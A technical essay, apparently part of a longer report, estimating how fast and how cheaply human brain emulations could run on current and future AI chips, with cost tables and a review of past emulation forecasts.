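With the same amount of computation, an operator could run one emulation at 100 times human speed or a hundred at human speed. The fast one would need a shortest delay of about a millisecond, which raises the latency ceiling to 333 times human speed. The hundred would need up to 100 times as much memory, 100 to 300 petabytes instead of 1 to 3. They might need less if they were all copies of one person and could not learn, because copies on the same chips could share a single table of synapses. Copies that learn would each need their own table, because their synapses would change in different ways.

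Extra memory does not always cost extra money, because every chip comes with some. At 1% of peak performance, the simple model needs 550,000 chips to run either a hundred brains or a single fast one, ignoring the fast emulation's communication losses. The hundred brains would fit in the chips' memory, while the single fast brain would leave about 99% of it empty.

Better software makes one fast emulation cheaper relative to a hundred separate brains. If the software achieves 10% of the chips' peak performance, the fast emulation needs only 55,000 chips for its arithmetic, but the hundred brains still fill 360,000. The hundred would then cost more than six times as much for the same number of subjective hours.

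#### Which work suits which

Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours of thought, 100 of which must be done in order because each step depends on the last. One emulation at 100 times human speed finishes in 10 hours. A hundred emulations at human speed take 109 hours, 100 for the sequential part and 9 for the rest. If all the work could be divided, both would take 10 hours. Even then, if each emulation first had to spend 200 hours of thought learning the subject, the fast one would take 12 hours and the group 210.

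Many jobs are better suited to a group of slower emulations than to a single fast one. A hundred emulations can talk to a hundred patients at once, and if they come from different people, they bring different skills. Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a single fast emulation doing two tasks avoids coordination but is probably less skilled at one of them and loses time switching. He expected speed to be most useful in design and management, for example when one very fast mind writes all the parts of a large software project. It would also be useful in races between competing projects, in important negotiations, and in any project that lasts for much of the time the economy takes to double.

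As in his 1994 essay, Hanson expected many emulations to match the pace of the people or machines they deal with. Emulations that work together would settle on common speeds to be able to converse, so speeds would cluster around a few standard values.

#### Waiting

Ordinary computers do not speed up with the emulation. If a programmer spends 10% of the day waiting for software to compile or run, an emulation of that programmer running at 100 times human speed would get only about 9 times as much done. If waiting took up 1% of the day, it would get about 50 times as much done. A 30-second compile would feel like 50 minutes. The emulated programmer could prepare many tests and run them together, but would then have to remember what each was for.

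At a speed of 10 in the table above, the hardware also costs $166,000 per clock hour when the emulation is idle, so a five-minute wait for a person's answer costs about $14,000. The operator could pause the emulation and lend its processors to another, but the paused brain would still occupy memory unless the operator moved it to storage. Hanson expected temporary moves between fast and slow hardware to have substantial switching costs.

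### The slowest speed worth running

Slowing an emulation down saves computation but not memory. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reported how Hanson used this to estimate the slowest speed that would make economic sense. While computation is the larger cost, halving the speed nearly halves the bill. Once memory is the larger cost, slowing down further saves very little. The slowest emulations should therefore run at about the speed where the two costs are equal:

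slowest economical speed = cost of memory ÷ cost of computation at human speed

Using AI Impacts' figures for the brain's memory and computation, Hanson put this speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. At the middle speed, an emulation running since the universe began would have experienced about a year. He assumed that the ratio between the prices of memory and computation would stay roughly the same over the coming decades, since both had been falling at similar rates.

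The GPU table gives a very different result. The cost per subjective hour already rises steeply as the emulation slows below human speed, because the whole brain is kept in the chips' fast memory, which an operator can buy only together with expensive processors. A very slow emulation could instead keep its synapses on disks and pass them through a few processors a piece at a time.

If disks cost $20 per terabyte, the detailed model's 3 petabytes would cost $60,000, about as much as three-quarters of a GB300 chip at Colossus 2's cost per chip. At 1% of peak performance, that fraction of a chip would run the model at roughly a millionth of human speed, the fast end of Hanson's range. For the simple model, equal spending on disks and chips would give about 0.00005 of human speed, although hard disks would have difficulty delivering its synapse data that quickly. Hanson's lower speeds would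 follow only if a brain needed far more computation relative to its memory than these models do.

An emulation at a millionth of human speed would take eleven and a half days to experience one second. This could suit someone who wanted to reach the distant future cheaply, though storing the emulation without running it would cost even less. Researchers would want to test and talk to a first-generation emulation, so its lowest useful speed is much higher.

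### How many emulations the world's chips could run

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world's AI computing power in May 2026 at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, the NVIDIA chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. *Largest AI Data Center* gives a figure of 20.2 million H100 equivalents for chips sold through 2025, which excludes sales during 2026. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled in 2025.

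By the same measure, Colossus 2 is equivalent to 1.112 million H100s, so the world's stock of chips equaled about 18 such clusters. Multiplying the number of human-speed emulations Colossus 2 could run by 18 gives a rough worldwide total, assuming the chips ran nothing else.

| Model | At peak | At 1% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Detailed, updated on spikes | 670 | 12 |
| Detailed, updated every step | 2 | fewer than 1 |

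Memory capacity sets the two largest numbers in the peak column. The conversion is approximate because the H100 measure counts 8-bit operations. For the same score on that measure, an actual H100 can do about twice as much ordinary arithmetic as the chips in Colossus 2, so a stock with many older chips could run somewhat more emulations where arithmetic is the limit.

The figure of 12 also assumes that chips in different places could run one emulation together, which they could not do at human speed. Light in an optical cable takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, far longer than the shortest delays between neurons. A single site would therefore have to hold all 650,000 chips that the detailed model needs at 1% of peak, about 1.5 times as many as Colossus 2 has. In practice, the same chips would run more emulations, each below human speed.

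#### Competing for chips

Anyone who wanted to run an emulation would have to outbid the companies that already use these chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five leading AI developers at the end of 2025 that add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. These include 1.7 million for OpenAI, which used them for research and a service with around a billion users. One detailed emulation running at human speed would take about 1.6 million if the chips reached 1% of their peak performance.

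Rents show how strong the competition for chips is. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, from October 2026 to June 2029, for roughly 110,000 NVIDIA GPUs and related equipment. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, more than five times the $2.10 calculated from hardware and electricity costs. At that rent, a subjective hour at human speed would cost about $65,000 for the simple model and $7.5 million for the detailed one, if both ran at 1% of the chips' peak performance.

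If an hour of a highly skilled person's work costs $200, even the simple model on hardware its operator owns would cost about 60 times as much. A customer who only wanted the work done would hire the living person, or use an AI model that shares the same kind of chips among many users. The first emulations would need backers who wanted something that neither could provide, such as the continued life of a particular person or an experiment on a brain whose every neuron they could observe. They would have little reason to pay for high speed. One hour at 10 times human speed gives 10 hours of experience, and for the same price they could run the simple model at human speed for about 14 hours.

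## How the limits rise over time

A project that starts later gets better hardware for the same money. People often attribute this to "Moore's law", a phrase that covers four trends. These trends progress at different rates and affect an emulation in different ways.

### Four trends called Moore's law

Strictly, Moore's law concerns only the number of transistors on a chip, which Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore predicted in 1975 would double every two years. NVIDIA's chips roughly kept to this pace between 2020 and 2024, but only by joining two pieces of silicon together. The A100 of 2020 has 54 billion transistors. The B200 of 2024 has 208 billion, but each of its two pieces has only about twice as many as the A100.

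More transistors make room for more arithmetic units. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the 16-bit speed of AI chips rose by 36% a year. He attributed this to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI.

Computation per dollar has grown faster, by 49% a year according to Epoch AI, with a likely range of 36% to 66%. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but does roughly 200 times as much computation. Most of that gain comes from tensor cores working on low-precision numbers, which are of little use to a brain simulation. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the P100 reaches about 10 teraFLOP/s and the GB300 about 80, so the GB300 does only about 1.5 times as much per dollar after nine years.

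*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) gives a growth rate of 55% a year for 16-bit computation per watt.

The total stock of chips is growing fastest, because companies are also spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year, to 70 million terabytes per second. That is about 20 times the bandwidth of Colossus 2.

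| Trend | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, A100 to B200 | 40% | 7 years |
| Computation per dollar | 49% | 6 years |
| Computation per watt | 55% | 5 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 150% | 2.5 years |

Computation per dollar sets the price of an hour of emulated thought, and computation per watt sets how fast an emulation can run on a given power supply. The total computing power of the world's AI chips matters to anyone who wants to assemble a very large machine quickly, but it can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long. The world's AI chips would cost roughly $640 billion at Colossus 2's prices. After ten years of such growth, with computation per dollar rising 49% a year, they would cost more than $110 trillion, about as much as the world economy produces in a year.

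### Why clock rates stopped rising

Between 1994 and 2004, the clock rate of Intel's fastest processors rose from 100 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz. This sped up every program, including the parts that cannot be divided among processors. The rise then stopped, and DeepChip (2013), a newsletter for chip designers, described clock rates as stuck at 2 to 3 gigahertz while the number of cores kept growing.

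The earlier rise depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to its capacitance, the square of its voltage and the clock rate. Shrinking a transistor to 0.7 times its original width reduces its capacitance by the same factor, and engineers could lower the voltage by that factor too. Even with the clock running 1.4 times as fast, each transistor then used about half its original power (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4). It also took up half the area, so the chip got no hotter.

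A lower supply voltage requires a lower threshold, the voltage at which a transistor switches on. But the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor grows about tenfold each time the threshold falls by a tenth of a volt. By the mid-2000s leakage was using so much power that engineers could no longer lower the voltage much below 1 volt. At a constant voltage, the same shrink and increase in clock rate leave each transistor using almost the same power in half the area, which doubles the heat per square centimetre. Chipmakers therefore held the clock rate steady and used the extra transistors for more cores.

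An emulation can use those cores because its neurons work in parallel. But extra cores do not reduce the time it takes to send a message across the network, launch a GPU kernel or wait for the slowest processor. These delays set the emulation's maximum speed, and faster clocks would have reduced some of them.

### The memory wall

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic for decades, a problem known as the memory wall. *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) states that processing power had grown by 60% a year since the 1980s and memory performance by only 7%. More recently, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak computation has tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between chips, by a factor of 1.4. These rates match the 20-year increases reported in *AI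 and Memory Wall* (2024), which were 60,000, 100 and 30 times respectively.

The gap is smaller for the newest chips but still wide. The table shows growth over two years, calculated from annual rates in *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) and *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of remote computing for self-driving cars.

| Source | Computation | Memory bandwidth | Network |
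|---|---|---|---|
| *AI and Memory Wall*, 20 years | 3 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| *Can the Cloud Drive?*, 2020–2025 | 2.7 times | 1.7 times | not given |
| *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* | 2.2 times | not given | 1.6 to 1.7 times |

The gap is narrower still for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the kind a brain simulation uses. From the P100 to the GB300, the speed of this arithmetic grew about eightfold, while memory bandwidth grew elevenfold, from 0.73 to 8 terabytes per second. Brain simulations reached only about 1% of peak speed mainly because they were already short of memory bandwidth, and newer chips have not made the shortage much worse.

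Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing power. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 but only 540 times the memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Even so, its 5.4 petabytes are enough for a human brain emulation, which needs 1 to 3 petabytes. But its 1.74 exaFLOP/s would run a model that needs 10¹⁹ operations per simulated second at no more than 17% of human speed.

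In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected memory capacity to grow faster than access speed, so that a processor would take increasingly long to go through all its data. They thought emulations might then need many small processors, each with its own memory. In GPUs, access speed has so far kept up with capacity. An A100 with 80 gigabytes takes about 40 milliseconds to read its whole memory, and a GB300 with 278 gigabytes takes about 35.

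#### Ways around it

*Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) lists three remedies: caches, wider connections to memory, and processing inside the memory. A cache is a small, fast store for data that a program uses repeatedly. It helps with the state of the neurons, which changes at every step, but much less with the synapses, since each spike involves a different set of them.

Some chips replace ordinary memory with SRAM, the fast memory used in caches. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Groq's chip holds a few hundred megabytes and reads them at about 80 terabytes per second, while Cerebras's wafer-sized chip holds tens of gigabytes and reads them at petabytes per second. But these chips hold too little for a brain emulation to fit on a few of them. At 40 gigabytes per wafer, storing 1 to 3 petabytes of synapse data would take 25,000 to 75,000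 wafers.

Neuromorphic machines, whose circuits imitate neurons, keep synapses next to the circuits that use them and do work only when spikes arrive. Intel's Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Emulating a human brain with 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 such machines.

#### Latency

Latency has improved more slowly than bandwidth. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted trends in which access time fell tenfold every 18.9 years for main memory and every 29.3 years for disks. At the main-memory rate, delays would shrink by a factor of 3.4 in ten years.

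Network latency could not fall that far in a machine the size of a hall. Suppose a spike takes three hops and 3 microseconds to cross the machine, of which 0.5 microseconds is travel time through 100 metres of optical cable. If everything except the travel time became 3.4 times faster, the total would still be about 1.2 microseconds. For a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, the ceiling would rise from 33 to about 80 times human speed. Going higher would require a more compact machine.

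### Ten years ahead

The next table applies the growth rates from Zanichelli and colleagues to a cluster with as many chips as Colossus 2. The cluster runs the five-compartment model with synapses that update only when spikes arrive.

| Limit | Speed factor now | Growth in ten years | Speed factor in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at peak | 67 | 243 times | 16,000 |
| Memory bandwidth at peak | 1,200 | 10.5 times | 12,000 |
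| Network bandwidth, worst case | 18 | 5.4 times | 100 |
| Latency, three hops | 33 | 1 to 3.4 times | 33 to 110 |
| Arithmetic at today's 1% of peak | 0.67 | 10.5 times | 7 |

The last row grows with memory bandwidth because processors that reach only 1% of their peak are mostly waiting for data. Faster arithmetic does not shorten the wait, so multiplying 0.67 by 243 would overestimate the speed, at about 160. By the end of the decade, the same program would use only about 0.04% of the processors' peak.

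With software like today's, memory access would therefore still be the tightest limit after ten years, and the emulation would run at about 6 times human speed once latency is included. Software that used the chips well would instead be limited by the network, to somewhere between 30 and 100 times human speed. The simple model of point neurons is already near the network limit. At 1% of peak, it could run at 23 times human speed today, and ten years' growth in memory bandwidth with no improvement in latency would raise that to only 32 times.

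The memory wall is clearest for a program that updates every synapse at every step. In ten years, processors would be able to do the arithmetic for such a program at 850 times human speed, but memory bandwidth would limit it to 1.2 times human speed.

Future chips will probably also cost more. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 5.6% a year and memory size per dollar by 5.8%. At 1% of peak, an hour of experience for the detailed model costs nearly $1.4 million today. In ten years, it would cost about $26,000 if the cost fell in line with computation per dollar, but about $810,000 if it fell in line with memory bandwidth per dollar.

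The forecast for electricity is similarly uncertain. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that memory bandwidth per watt grows 19.4% a year. An emulation that needs 14 gigawatts at CerebroSim's efficiency would need 2.4 gigawatts in ten years if efficiency grew at that rate, or 0.17 gigawatts if it grew as fast as computation per watt.

### Two forecasts and the hardware of 2026

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a $1 million machine could emulate a human brain in real time. The dates people usually quote, 2019, 2033 and 2044, come from the faster of their two projections. That projection assumes that computation per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years, as it seemed to be doing for supercomputers. The slower projection, based on ordinary commercial computers, assumes tenfold growth every 6.4 years.

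| Level of detail | FLOP/s for real time | Supercomputer trend | Commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity in compartments | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Small molecules in the cell's chemistry | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

In 2026, $1 million buys about 12 GB300 chips at Colossus 2's cost per chip, with a combined peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Dividing El Capitan's speed by a typical supercomputer price of $600 million gives about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per $1 million. The supercomputer trend predicted roughly 7.5 × 10¹⁷ for 2026, hundreds of times too high. The commodity trend predicted 2.3 × 10¹⁵, which is between the two actual figures. Adjusting for inflation since 2007 would change these comparisons by less than a factor of two.

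The date of 2019 for spiking neurons was therefore far too early, but 2042 still looks reasonable. The roadmap's own assumptions multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and correcting the requirement to that figure would move the 2042 date to about 2048. For a project with $1 billion to spend, Sandberg and Bostrom subtracted 19 years from the commodity dates, which gives 2023 for their original requirement of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That was also a good forecast, since El Capitan passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2024 for about $1 billion or less.

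Supercomputers had improved quickly partly because each generation had more processors, but Sandberg and Bostrom warned that energy, cooling and space might soon prevent further increases in their number. The fastest machine reached 1 petaFLOP/s in 2008, and today's fastest, LineShine, reaches about 2,200. Speed has therefore increased tenfold every 5.4 years, compared with every 3.9 years in the trend they had observed.

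The roadmap's memory forecast was also too optimistic. It predicted that $1 million would buy 8 petabytes by 2019, enough for its spiking model. Even at $5 a gigabyte, that sum buys only 0.2 petabytes of ordinary memory, or about 0.003 petabytes if spent on GB300 chips.

#### Sandberg's 2014 model

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) covered scanning and neuroscience as well as computers. It generated 100,000 possible futures. For each one, it randomly drew a required level of detail, centred on detailed electrical models, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It fitted an S-shaped curve to past computing prices to estimate when that budget would buy enough hardware. Scanning research began at a random time within 30 years and took about another ten, while the timing of the neuroscience varied much more. Emulation became possible once the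 hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

In the futures where emulation succeeded, the median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. In a fifth of all futures, hardware levelled off before it was good enough.

The results depended heavily on the assumed computing trend. A different set of historical prices gave a median of 2059, but with those prices hardware fell short in 51% of futures. Replacing the S-curve with steady exponential growth gave a median of 2115, because the exponential followed the slower long-term trend instead of the rapid growth after 2000. Sandberg cautioned that the model mostly combined his own guesses.

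The median S-curve now looks too steep. It rises from about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) per dollar in 2007 to 7.7 × 10²⁰ in 2100, which requires tenfold growth every 4.5 years. AI chips have taken about 5.8 years to achieve the same gain, even counting their low-precision operations. But Sandberg's largest budget was $1 billion, and Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion. At the present rate of improvement, spending 36 times as much makes a given level of computing available about nine years earlier.

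### Which technology arrives last

According to Diplomatic Courier's review of *The Age of Em*, Hanson's scenario requires three technologies: cheap and highly parallel computers, scans that capture a brain's connections and chemistry, and good models of each type of brain cell. The speed of the first emulation depends on which arrives last. In his 1994 essay, Hanson described uploads as fast because he assumed the cell models would arrive after the computers.

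*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a similar question about AI. According to Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), if hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level system will appear as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it, leaving little computing power for extra copies. If software is the obstacle, computers will keep improving until someone solves the problem, and by then there will be enough hardware to run many copies, or faster ones, immediately. Sandberg called this spare capacity a hardware overhang and noted that brain emulations could have one too.

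#### If computing is last

Suppose a scan and a working model are ready, and the largest available cluster can run the emulation at a tenth of human speed. The emulation uses the whole cluster, so there is no room for a second copy, and a ten-minute conversation takes 100 minutes. The table shows how long the emulation would take to speed up if only the hardware changed, ignoring latency.

| What sets the pace | Growth | Time to human speed | Time to 10 times human speed |
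|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 1.6 times in two years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Peak computation per chip | 3 times in two years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Clusters growing as fast as AI chip sales | 2.5 times a year | 2.5 years | 5 years |

Better software on the same chips could shorten all of these times.

People would also have plenty of warning in this case, because emulations of smaller brains would come first. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, and that a macaque has 14% as many. If the commodity trend held, a mouse emulation would become affordable 19 years before a human one at the same level of detail, and a macaque one about 5 years before.

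#### If scanning or neuroscience is last

Suppose instead that a $36 billion machine could already run the detailed model at human speed, but the scan and the cell models take ten more years. That speed is slightly higher than Colossus 2 could reach at 1% of its peak performance. If computation per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the same money will then buy 54 times as much computation. The project could start with 54 emulations at human speed or one faster emulation. If latency limits speed to 33 times human speed, the single emulation would run at about 20 times human speed, because communication time would offset the rest of the gain.

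After a 30-year delay, the same money would buy about 157,000 times as much computation. The latency ceiling would still limit how fast a single emulation could run, so the extra computation would mainly allow more copies.

Memory would limit the number of copies. Colossus 2 could hold about 37 brains of 3 petabytes each. If memory per dollar keeps growing by only 5.8% a year, the same budget would hold about 65 after ten years and 200 after thirty. Any further copies would have to share synapses, so they could not learn. If memory bandwidth per dollar sets the speed, the same money would buy only 1.7 times as much emulation after ten years.

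Sandberg's model has no such memory limit, so it allows much larger overhangs. It estimates how many emulations $1 million could run when the first one becomes possible. That number is between 0.001 and 1 if hardware is the last requirement to be met, but it reaches several billion in the top quarter of cases if scanning or neuroscience is last. Sandberg questioned how seriously to take the most extreme cases, which occur when the brain turns out to be simple and the breakthrough comes late.

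The effects of a delay would depend on whether scanning or neuroscience caused it. If scanning is slow only because there are too few microscopes, money can speed it up, and Sandberg noted that a few scanned brains might serve as templates for many emulations. If neuroscience is the cause, researchers could find the missing piece suddenly, perhaps after years of little apparent progress. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that small projects with modest computers might then move quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating humans.

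#### What is holding emulation back now

In Sandberg's main model, hardware came last in 56% of successful futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With the alternative price data, neuroscience came last in 51% and hardware in 32%.

Zanichelli and colleagues judged in 2025 that a shortage of data was a more fundamental limitation than memory or interconnects. Some of the missing data are wiring diagrams. After software traces the neurons in a scan, people must correct its mistakes, which could cost $1 billion or more for a whole mouse brain. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so at the same cost per neuron the corrections would cost more than $1 trillion. PATHFINDER, an AI system from 2025, reportedly corrects high-quality scans 84 times faster. If the cost fell by the same factor, correcting a human brain scan would cost about $14 billion, less than half the price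 of Colossus 2.

The other part of the shortage is harder to fix with money. A wiring diagram does not show how strongly each cell responds to its inputs, and nobody has recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Many different settings of a model can reproduce the same recorded activity, so researchers also have to stimulate individual neurons and measure the effects. They very rarely have both recordings and a wiring diagram from the same animal.

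Whether an overhang is already building up depends on how much detail an emulation needs. If point neurons are enough, the largest clusters may already be able to run a human brain at human speed or faster, and every year without a scan adds spare capacity. If five compartments per neuron are enough, these clusters can run one at close to human speed even with inefficient software.

Colossus 2, running at 1% of its peak, would need to be about 6,000 times faster to emulate a human brain at human speed in as much detail as the mouse-cortex simulation. That would take 37 years if speed grew with the memory bandwidth of each chip, 16 years if it grew with peak computation, and 9 or 10 years if clusters also grew as fast as chip sales. The Allen Institute's estimate of a few decades for human emulation falls within the same range, so hardware could be the last requirement to be met at that level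 of detail.
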